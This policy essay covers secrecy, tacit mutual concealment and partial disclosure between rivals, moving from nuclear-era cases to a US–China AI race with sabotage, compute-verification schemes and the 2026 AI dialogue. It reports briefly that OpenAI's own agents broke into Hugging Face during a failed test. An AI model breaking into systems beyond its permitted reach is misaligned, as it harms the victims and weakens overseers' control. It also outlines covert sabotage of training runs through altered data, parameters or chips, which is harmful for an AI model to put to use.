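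Michael Gordin's *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009) focuses more on how each government gathered and interpreted information about the other. Soviet scientists could not build a bomb from stolen documents and the Smyth report alone, and had to test and reinterpret both. Americans had few facts about the Soviet project and relied on assumptions. Gordin's approach makes the argument over a single conversation with Stalin seem too narrow, because neither side's fears came only from what the other's leader had told it.

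The failure of the American plan for international control, which Bernard Baruch presented in June 1946 and the Soviets rejected, is often cited as proof that disclosure was hopeless, but it is weak evidence. The plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until inspectors were at work everywhere. Baruch also presented it after the bombing of Hiroshima, the London foreign ministers' conference and Gouzenko's defection, so it did not test the effect of approaching the Soviets early.

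Holloway's view seems more likely to be right about the bomb itself. Stalin started a crash programme as soon as he saw what the weapon could do, and it is hard to imagine him giving that up in exchange for being told about it. Disclosure might still have made relations somewhat less hostile. It would have revealed little, because he already knew, but there was a real risk that it would lead to an earlier Soviet programme. The case for Bohr's approach was therefore reasonable but modest, and better than the case for relying on a monopoly that lasted four years.

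### What carries over to AI

Some of these lessons apply to any leader. Officials decided what to tell Stalin without knowing what he already knew, and those who trusted secrecy most also most overestimated how well it worked. American officials today can't be sure which of their companies' secrets Beijing already has. The forecasts also suggest that the head of a successful project may be a poor judge of how long others will need to repeat it. He has seen how hard the work was, but his competitors can avoid some of his mistakes.

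The parallel between restricting uranium and restricting chips is more complicated. The United States now restricts advanced chips, as Groves hoped to restrict uranium, and chips may be easier to control because no one can dig them out of the ground. But Groves was wrong to rely on the scarcity of uranium to predict how long the Soviet Union would need to build a bomb. Chinese developers also don't have to start from scratch, because they can copy from products that American companies sell.

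Other features of 1945 have no close equivalent today. The Soviet Union was an ally that had lost millions of people fighting Germany, so Stalin could take American silence as a sign that the alliance was already over. Beijing, by contrast, expects Washington to keep military secrets from it, so it would infer less about American intentions from discovering one. A single government also ran the bomb project, and with British consent Roosevelt could have told Stalin about it whenever he chose. An American president deciding whether to disclose an AI lead depends on private companies to report what they have.

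Everyone at the New Mexico test knew within seconds whether the bomb had worked. Because success would be that clear, Bohr could name the period in which he wanted Roosevelt to act, and the Franck group could name the moment when the race would start. AI improves in many small steps and has no such test, so officials who wanted to follow Bohr's advice would have to approach Beijing without knowing how much time they had left.

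## Secrecy that both rivals tacitly keep

In 1945 Truman told Stalin as little as he could about the atomic bomb. By 1951 both men were concealing that Soviet and American pilots were shooting at each other over Korea.

In tacit mutual secrecy, both rivals know of a hostile or secret act and neither makes it public. Each government sees that the other is saying nothing and does the same, without a signed agreement. Both hide the act from their citizens, their legislatures and other countries, whereas a government that practises deception tries to make its rival believe something false. A state that hid its lead in AI could end up in this position if its rival discovered the lead and damaged the project, and both then stayed quiet.

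### Why a government would keep its rival's secret

A government would normally gain by exposing a rival's covert operation, because publicity embarrasses the rival and helps others resist it. In *Secret Wars*, the political scientist Austin Carson (2018) tries to explain the exceptions by studying secret foreign interventions in wars, including those in Spain, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. Rival great powers almost always detected the operations but often kept quiet because they feared that a small war would grow into a regional or world war.

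In Carson's account, leaders who want to keep a war small face two dangers. Voters and hawkish politicians may demand revenge for an attack they learn about, and the rival may mistake a limited operation for the start of a large one. Secrecy reduces both dangers. A leader whose public does not know about an attack is freer to hold back, and a rival who sees that the attacker is trying to hide an operation can infer that the attacker wants to keep the war small. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy 2019) quotes Carson's description of this message as a "blend of moderate resolve and moderate restraint", meaning that the attacker cares enough to act but not enough to risk a big war.

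The victim also signals by staying quiet that it wants to keep the conflict within limits. In the E-International Relations interview *Austin Carson* (2019), Carson says that a government that exposes a breach of well-known limits suggests it doesn't care much about them.

Governments sometimes keep up denials that nobody believes, partly because an official admission puts pressure on the other side to respond, while a rumour leaves it room to do nothing. Carson calls such cases open secrets. He thinks press coverage weakens secrecy's protection against escalation but doesn't remove it.

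The arrangement lasts only if both governments fear a large war more than they want to win the small one. Each also has to see what the other is doing, the operation has to be small enough to deny, and everyone else who knows has to keep quiet. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* (2020), Jessica Weeks objects that Carson doesn't explain this last condition, since each government stays quiet partly because the others do. John Schuessler argues in the same discussion that great powers fight secretly when they can accept losing, so he doubts that Carson's theory would apply to a war between the United States and China over Taiwan.

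Carson's theory accounted for 12 of the 16 interventions in the book, by his own count. This is a good result, but he tested the theory on wars in progress, where he thinks secrecy is most likely, and the records of secret operations are incomplete. *Secret Wars*, a Hudson Institute review, adds that no government intervenes merely to keep a conflict limited, so the theory explains one motive among several. Carson himself excludes covert action in peacetime and isolated raids, which governments often keep secret for other reasons. Sabotage of an AI project would probably fall into one of these groups. His theory can suggest how the two governments might behave after the sabotage, but his cases don't show that they would behave that way.

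### Soviet pilots in the Korean War

China entered the Korean War in October 1950 without an air force that could protect the bridges its army needed. Stalin had refused to send ground troops, but he reluctantly sent fighter units, whose pilots began fighting in November. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley* reports that most of the units came from the force that defended the Soviet Union against American bombers.

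According to the historian Kathryn Weathersby in American RadioWorks' *Avoiding World War III*, Soviet pilots in the Korean War wore Chinese uniforms, flew aircraft with Chinese markings and had orders to speak Korean over the radio. They could not fly over territory held by the US-led United Nations forces, in case one was shot down and identified. The pilots soon went back to speaking Russian, and the Americans heard them.

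By January 1951 American intelligence had noticed a network of Soviet-controlled radio stations in North Korea and Manchuria. On 30 March the CIA (1951) reported what it called the first acceptable evidence of Soviet pilots in combat. US Air Force listeners had intercepted conversations "in excellent Russian" between aircraft and ground controllers, and the traffic was too urgent to be training. The CIA expected the Soviets to limit themselves to protecting Chinese and North Korean supply lines.

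American analysts later concluded from intercepts that Soviet pilots had flown at least 75% of the MiG-15s in combat over North Korea between March and May 1952, and Chinese pilots only about 10%. *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea*, a US intelligence estimate from mid-1952, described "a de facto air war" between the United Nations and the Soviet Union. It judged that Moscow felt safe sending more aircraft as long as it used the same methods, but knew that flying over United Nations territory would gravely risk a world war. Washington had inferred these limits from Soviet behaviour, without any negotiation.

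The operation was very large for a secret. Later estimates put Soviet personnel in the air war at 40,000 to 70,000, and according to Soviet records, they shot down 1,097 enemy aircraft. American officials still blamed the Chinese. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, said China had become one of the world's major air powers. The Washington Times (2003) contrasts his statement with American pilots' memories of hearing Russian voices every day.

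Weathersby says that Truman deliberately went along with the fiction to prevent a public outcry for war against the Soviet Union. Twelve days after the CIA's report, Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, who wanted to extend the war to China and had strong support in Congress. Proof that Soviet pilots were killing Americans would have helped MacArthur's case.

The secret began to come out soon after the armistice of July 1953. Press articles from that August, held in a file the NSA has declassified, said that intercepts had revealed Soviet involvement as early as January 1951. In September an American general said openly that Soviet formations had fought as units, according to Press' *Soviet Pilots in Korea* (1953). Washington kept the intelligence classified for decades, but the silence had mattered most during the fighting.

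The case of the Soviet pilots in Korea is good evidence that two hostile governments can keep a secret together for more than two years, but weaker evidence that their silence prevented a wider war. Truman had already refused to attack China after its army entered Korea openly, so he might also have resisted pressure over a few hundred Soviet pilots. Stalin's ban on flying over enemy territory also reduced the danger, even though he imposed it partly for secrecy.

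Washington chose differently in 1983, when it released its intercepts after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner. The dead were civilians from many countries, and the public already knew the aircraft was missing.

### The strike on a Syrian reactor

On the night of 5–6 September 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building near Deir ez-Zor in eastern Syria. Israel believed the building was a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help, that would produce plutonium for weapons. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert had asked President George W. Bush to bomb it, but Bush preferred to try diplomacy first.

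Syria announced the same day that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions, but it said nothing about a reactor. President Bashar al-Assad later described the target as an unused military building. Syria cleared the wreckage and put up a new building on the site. Israel's government did not admit to the strike until March 2018, and its military censor restricted what Israeli newspapers could print.

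In his memoir *Decision Points* (2010), Bush recalls suggesting that they reveal the operation after a while to isolate Syria. Olmert wanted complete secrecy because he feared that publicity would corner Assad and force him to retaliate. Carson's theory uses almost exactly this reasoning, although it excludes isolated raids.

Assad did not retaliate. He had other reasons for restraint, since Israel was much stronger and a public complaint would have drawn attention to a reactor that Syria had not declared to international inspectors. In April 2008, more than seven months after the strike, American officials published their evidence, including photographs from inside the building, and Syria still did not retaliate. Silence may have been most useful in the first days, when Assad had to decide what to do and could still pretend that he had lost nothing important.

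The case shows that a government can attack a secret project without starting a war. But Syria had no nuclear weapons and probably only one such reactor, so Israel could destroy the project in one night. China could not do the same to American AI, which is spread over many data centres, and the United States could retaliate with far more damage than Syria could.

### If a rival sabotaged a hidden AI project

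No government is publicly known to have sabotaged another country's AI project. Chinese companies have allegedly copied American models, but copying a model does not damage it. The lack of known cases proves little, because the public record would look the same if two governments had kept such an attack quiet.

Most writing on sabotage since 2025 has been about whether it would deter a race to superintelligence, with less attention to what the victim should say afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, suggest that covert sabotage could involve insiders altering training data or a model's parameters, or hackers making chips fail more often, so that the finished model disappoints its developers. Training runs have unpredictable results even without interference, which would hide many attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues expect such attacks to cause little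 diplomatic trouble.

They compare this to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Security researchers found it in 2010 after it had spread to other computers. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither government has acknowledged it. Iran did not start a war, but American officials later blamed Iranian hackers for attacks on American banks. Silence and deniability seem to have limited the conflict without ending it.

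Suppose Washington is hiding an advanced model and Beijing learns of it from a spy. Beijing could announce what it knows, but this would endanger the spy and might prompt other countries to start their own projects. Carson and Allison Carnegie found that American governments have kept quiet about some countries' nuclear programmes to avoid prompting others in a similar way. If Beijing is frightened enough to act, it might have hackers corrupt the next training run rather than expose the model.

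American engineers then find that the model is much worse than expected. They may spend weeks deciding whether they made a mistake, and longer working out who was responsible. If the evidence points to China, the president has to choose between a public accusation, a private warning, a covert response and doing nothing.

A public accusation would reveal the model Washington was hiding. Syria had the same problem with its reactor, since a government cannot easily complain about an attack on something it denies having. An accusation would also invite calls for punishment, and a president who had made the charge would look weak if he ignored them.

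Whether the leader should speak out about sabotage depends on whether silence would lead to more of it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that speaking out is worth 0.05 to the leader, because other companies can protect themselves and allies will help. It also creates a 20% chance that public anger will push the leader into an open conflict in which it loses 0.40, an expected loss of 0.08. The leader does better to say nothing. But if silence would encourage three more attacks that each do 0.02 of damage, the benefit of speaking out rises to 0.11, which exceeds the expected loss.

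Carson thinks that this secrecy might encourage attacks, because an attacker who expects the victim to keep quiet runs less risk. In the attack-or-wait model, too, an attack becomes attractive much earlier when the attacker has less to lose. The victim could still retaliate in secret. But Beijing would then face the same choice, and the two countries could damage each other's projects for years before any legislator heard of it.

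### What silence would hide

If both rivals keep an act of sabotage secret, other developers who use the same chips, software or contractors could suffer the same attack because nobody warned them. Sabotage could make a model dangerous as well as weak. An attacker who altered training data might not know how the finished model would behave, and a company unaware of the method might release the model. Researchers elsewhere might also mistake the fault for a general weakness in AI training methods.

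Silence also makes it harder to tell an accident from an attack. Suppose 2 training runs in 100 are sabotaged, 80% of those fail, and 10% of the others fail by themselves. Only about 14% of failures are then due to sabotage, but an official who wrongly believes that enemies sabotage 20 runs in 100 would put the figure at about 67%. Nobody can learn how common sabotage is if governments hide every case, so an official who has heard rumours of secret attacks may retaliate for a broken cooling system.

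The Hugging Face breach could have caused this kind of confusion, since an attack on that scale might have looked like a foreign operation. But Hugging Face announced the breach, and OpenAI soon traced it to its own agents. If a similar accident hit a Chinese laboratory and both governments kept quiet, Beijing might never be told it was an accident, or might not believe it.

Silence would also make it harder for governments to come to accept limited sabotage as normal, as Hendrycks and Khoja hope they will. Winter-Levy cites the lawyer Alexandra Perina's point that acts states refuse to admit cannot help form customary international law. Governments that never acknowledged sabotage would struggle to agree on which kinds were tolerable.

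### Whether the silence would last

Washington and Beijing both strongly want to avoid a large war, and of the conditions for tacit secrecy, the AI rivalry meets this one best. But that desire may weaken just when it matters most. If Schuessler is right that great powers fight quietly over things they can bear to lose, a rival that expected the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage might stop caring about keeping the conflict quiet. Minor sabotage early in a race is therefore more likely to stay secret than a last-minute attempt to stop superintelligence.

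Doubtful attribution is a more basic problem. American listeners could hear Russian voices over Korea for more than two years, so they knew whom they were fighting and could see the other side keeping to its limits. A corrupted training run offers no such evidence of who is responsible. If Beijing sabotages an American run and Washington says nothing, Beijing can't tell whether the Americans are showing restraint, preparing a response or still blaming their own engineers. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, but a victim that can't identify an attack or its source won't learn of the attacker's readiness from it. Washington could tell Beijing privately that it had been caught, perhaps on the incident channel that Washington announced in September 2026.

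Truman's government also controlled most of the evidence about the Soviet pilots, whereas private companies would hold most of the evidence of an attack on AI systems. Their engineers would probably notice the damage before any official did, outside security firms might investigate, and the saboteur's other victims could be in countries with no reason to protect either government. The employees who told journalists about unreleased models in November 2026 might well tell them about an attack too. Winter-Levy observes that satellite pictures, social media and amateur investigators have made covert operations in general harder to hide.

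Companies may also have to report an attack, though the law leaves wide gaps. A 2023 US Securities and Exchange Commission rule requires companies listed in the United States to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The attorney general can delay disclosure if it would seriously threaten national security. California's law on frontier AI requires companies to report tampering with a model's parameters only if someone dies or is injured. If an attack only made a training run fail, the company might therefore have nothing to report to the state, and an unlisted company might have no duty to tell investors publicly either.

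An American president could probably keep such an attack quiet for some weeks, particularly if the government ran the project itself. After that, newspapers would probably report the sabotage while officials in both countries declined to confirm it. This could still leave both leaders some room to hold back. But Weeks notes that voters may punish a democratic leader who seems passive or who has kept them in the dark, and a president who had kept quiet about an attack that then leaked could face both complaints at once. He might then retaliate more strongly than if he had announced the attack himself.

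## Telling some facts to some people

A government that keeps its AI lead out of the newspapers can still tell Beijing about it in private, and one that boasts about a model can still refuse to explain how its developers built it. The likely effects of telling a rival depend on which of the five kinds of fact it learns:

| Fact revealed to a rival | Deterrence | Reassurance | Exposure to attack | Copying |
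|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a project exists | Little | Little, though a lie about it does harm if exposed | Tells spies to start looking | Little, unless the rival had doubted that such a project was worth trying |
| What its systems can do | Some against ordinary aggression | Some if the lead is small | Higher if the lead looks decisive | Shows what is possible, and lets outsiders distil a model if they can use it |
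| How developers built them | Almost none | Some, if the facts concern safety | Little change | The most help |
| Where the computers are | None, unless the sites are hard to destroy | Necessary for inspections | The largest increase | Little, except as a guide for spies |
| What the state intends | Some, if it threatens to punish an attack | The most, if the rival believes it | Lower if the rival expects restraint | None |

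Peaceful intentions seem like the best thing to reveal, but a state usually can't convince a rival of them without also revealing facts from other rows, such as where its computers are.

Some of the most useful secrets are about the response to an attack rather than the AI itself. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society. The specialists ranked a national strategy for deterring foreign theft or sabotage of AI as the most important project, but not among the ten most cost-effective. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security, but they have less to gain from this proposal than from the others because deterrence is mainly a job for governments.

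Washington could publish a short version of such a strategy, stating which acts it would treat as an attack and that it would respond to them. It could keep its planned responses and its methods of tracing saboteurs in a longer classified version. Beijing would then know what to avoid without learning how to escape detection. But a president who had publicly promised to respond would find it harder to ignore a minor act of sabotage.

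### How much an inspector should see

Inspections are the most demanding form of partial disclosure. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states seldom agree to limit weapons even when doing so would save both sides money. They think the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, is incomplete because a state can prove that it is keeping an agreement by letting inspectors in. But inspectors also learn other things, such as how to attack a military base they search for banned weapons.

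Inspections under an agreement must therefore be thorough enough to catch cheating, or the inspected state will cheat. But they must not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to break the agreement and use what it has learned.

An example with invented numbers shows how these requirements can conflict. Suppose inspectors have a probability τ of catching a state that cheats, and the state gains 0.30 from cheating if it isn't caught and loses 0.20 if it is. The state will keep the agreement when 0.20τ is at least 0.30(1 − τ), so τ must be at least 0.60. Suppose the agreement is worth 0.40 to the inspecting state, while attacking is worth 0.25 without inspections and 0.25 + 0.20τ with them. The inspecting state will keep the agreement only if τ is no higher than 0.75. Inspections with a 60% to 75% chance of catching a cheating state would therefore satisfy both sides.

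If inspectors learned more about possible targets, so that attacking was worth 0.25 + 0.30τ, the upper limit would fall to 0.50. No level of inspection would then work, even though both governments would prefer an agreement.

Coe and Vaynman's own model is more elaborate, and two of its results matter for AI. States can reach an agreement without inspectors if their satellites and spies already catch enough cheating. If inspections revealed nothing of military use, states could always agree, however tempting it was to cheat, because they could make inspections as thorough as they liked.

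The historical evidence fits this account fairly well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count, but failed to limit armies or air forces. Broader limits required inspections, which Britain resisted because it feared they would expose its weaknesses. Most Cold War arms agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor on its own.

The case of Iraq is less clear. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear that the United States would use the findings to help overthrow him. But as Baliga and Sjöström stressed, he also wanted his enemies to think he might still have the weapons.

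AI is a difficult case for inspectors because the same chips can train a dangerous model or answer customers' questions. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, observe that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that states do not want arms control to restrict the civilian ones. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be riskier at sites that hold other secrets. American data centres belong to private companies, and journalists already write about them, which should make inspections safer. But the data centres also hold the models' parameters, which a rival would want to steal, and the government may run classified work in the same buildings.

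### Confirming how much computing a site does

Suppose Washington and Beijing agree to tell each other before using more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model. Beijing wants to check an American site with 100,000 H100 chips, and Washington does not want to show what the site is training.

Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the whole site could reach the limit in about 12 days at full speed. Real training runs are less efficient, and at 40% of full speed the site would need about a month. A sealed meter on the electricity supply could confirm that the site was drawing the roughly 130 megawatts that so many chips need. Beijing would then know that the site could have broken the limit, but not whether it had, because the chips also use a lot of power when they are serving customers. The meter would be more useful at a small site. With 1,000 chips, a company would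 need about eight years to reach the limit, so Beijing could stop worrying about that site, taken alone.

Beijing would need a second measurement for the large site. When a company trains one large model, thousands of chips constantly exchange results. When it answers customers' questions, small groups of chips can work mostly on their own. A device on the cables between these groups could report only whether the traffic had stayed below an agreed level. Beijing would learn how large the site was and that it had probably not trained one huge model, but nothing about the code, the data or what the models could do. The test would be less reliable against newer techniques for training across distant computers, which need less traffic.

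The reports could still help a saboteur. A sudden change in traffic might show that an important training run had begun, which is when an attack would do the most damage. The two governments could reduce this danger by reporting only once a year. But if a state could exceed the limit and exploit the result within six months, a yearly report would come too late to warn its rival.

The governments would also have to trust the devices. Beijing might suspect that an American device gave false readings, and Washington might suspect that a Chinese one was spying. They could build a batch together, let each side choose some at random to take apart, and install the rest. The devices would not help Beijing find a site that Washington had not declared. A limit on computing would also allow more capable models every year as algorithms improved.

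### What has worked so far

Nuclear physicists have tested a method that could let an inspector check that a warhead is genuine without seeing its design. In an experiment published in 2016, researchers from Princeton and their colleagues passed neutrons through metal objects onto detectors that they had set in advance. An object that matched the approved pattern produced an even reading, which did not reveal its shape. However, the researchers used blocks of steel and aluminium, and no treaty has yet relied on the method.

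Proposals for AI, such as the code-checking system that Hendrycks and colleagues suggested, are at an earlier stage. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually check compliance with rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways. These include security features inside chips, separate devices attached to chips, and whistleblower programmes. But the researchers warned that many of the technologies had not been built or thoroughly tested.

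Governments can already check some narrower claims. Because satellite images show the approximate power of a large site, a limit on the number of very large data centres would need few inspectors. Outsiders can also confirm an impressive result without access to the model behind it, as they did with the Riemann proof, but only when the answer is easy to check.

The American companies are also about to try disclosing to a limited audience. In September 2026, six of them signed a voluntary accord with the White House on controlling their AI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December to monitor the safety of their models. An auditor could test a secret model and tell officials whether it was under control without publishing its abilities. Whether the government learns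 more this way will depend on who sees the findings and whether auditors can test every internal model.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have begun a much more modest exchange than any of these schemes would require. In May 2026, after President Trump visited Beijing, a Chinese spokesman said that the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials discussed AI on 20 September in New York, during trade talks led by Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on the AI discussion. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes that Trump was publicly rejecting such limits at the time.

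President Xi Jinping then visited Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries would discuss the risks and benefits of AI, hold their next exchange by November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had explained which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other.

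Bessent gave more detail in a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of the technology. He also wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Discussing these topics would reveal a little about methods and intentions, but not the size of the American lead. Testing before release would also miss models that companies use internally and never sell.

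Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more communication about the risks of AI and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent later told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, noted that this did not appear in any of the written statements released after the talks. Back in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports.

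It is unclear whether the dialogue itself took place in November. The Korea Times wrote that the promised exchange probably referred to the leaders' meeting, which did take place. Bessent had led people to expect a separate session at which technical officials would compare testing methods, but there is no public record of one. It may have been held confidentially or delayed.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. According to VOA, he told a panel that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each government therefore has a reason to protect what it knows.

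### What to report after an accident

The incident channel could be useful even if the broader talks achieve little. VOA's experts suggested several events that might prompt a message. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, suggested incidents that cause serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

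The attack on Hugging Face shows how such a message might work. If OpenAI's agents had instead broken into a Chinese company in July 2026, Washington could have told Beijing that the attack came from a failed test and not from the American government. It could also have supplied technical details to help the victim recognise and remove the agents. Beijing would have learned that an American company had agents capable of such an attack, but it could have worked this out from the damage. Washington would not have needed to explain how OpenAI had built the agents.

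Speed would have been a problem, since OpenAI took a week to trace the attack to its own agents. Triolo also said that both governments would first have to require major AI companies to report serious incidents to them. Otherwise, Beijing could send Washington an angry message about an incident that Washington didn't know had happened.

### Misleading selections, cheap promises and spying

A state can mislead a rival by choosing which facts to reveal. Suppose that Washington's best model is far ahead of China's in six fields and level with it in four. Washington could look harmless by showing Beijing only the results from those four. If Beijing instead chooses three of the ten fields at random, the chance that all three are level is about 3%. Letting the rival choose the tests is therefore a good safeguard, as long as the model it tests is the state's best. The governments could also agree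 on what to report before either side knows the results, so that a missing report would be noticed.

The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions shows how little a private assurance proves. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Beijing can't see whether a person or a program approved an American strike, and an officer who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds might technically satisfy the rule.

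Incident reports have a similar weakness, since a government that attacked on purpose would also call it an accident. A report helps only if it includes evidence the victim can check, such as records of the agents' activity that the victim can compare with its own. But both governments want to avoid a war over a real accident, so they have more reason to be honest about one than about their military plans. Honest reports of small incidents would also make it easier for a rival to believe a report of a large one.

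Talks can also be used to gather intelligence, and some of their American supporters recommend them for this reason. Jeannette Chu, a former American diplomat in Beijing, told an audience in July that dialogue is how the United States gets "visibility into where China is going". She added that without it Washington could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it" (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials who read this would have good reason to choose delegates who know very little.

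The two sides could limit this problem by discussing how to test for a danger while keeping their own results private. This would still carry some risk, since a government's choice of tests shows what it is worried about, and a developer could use a good test of hacking skill to train a model to hack better. Tests of whether a model obeys instructions or hides its reasoning would be safer to share, because a rival that copied them would mainly gain more control over its own models.
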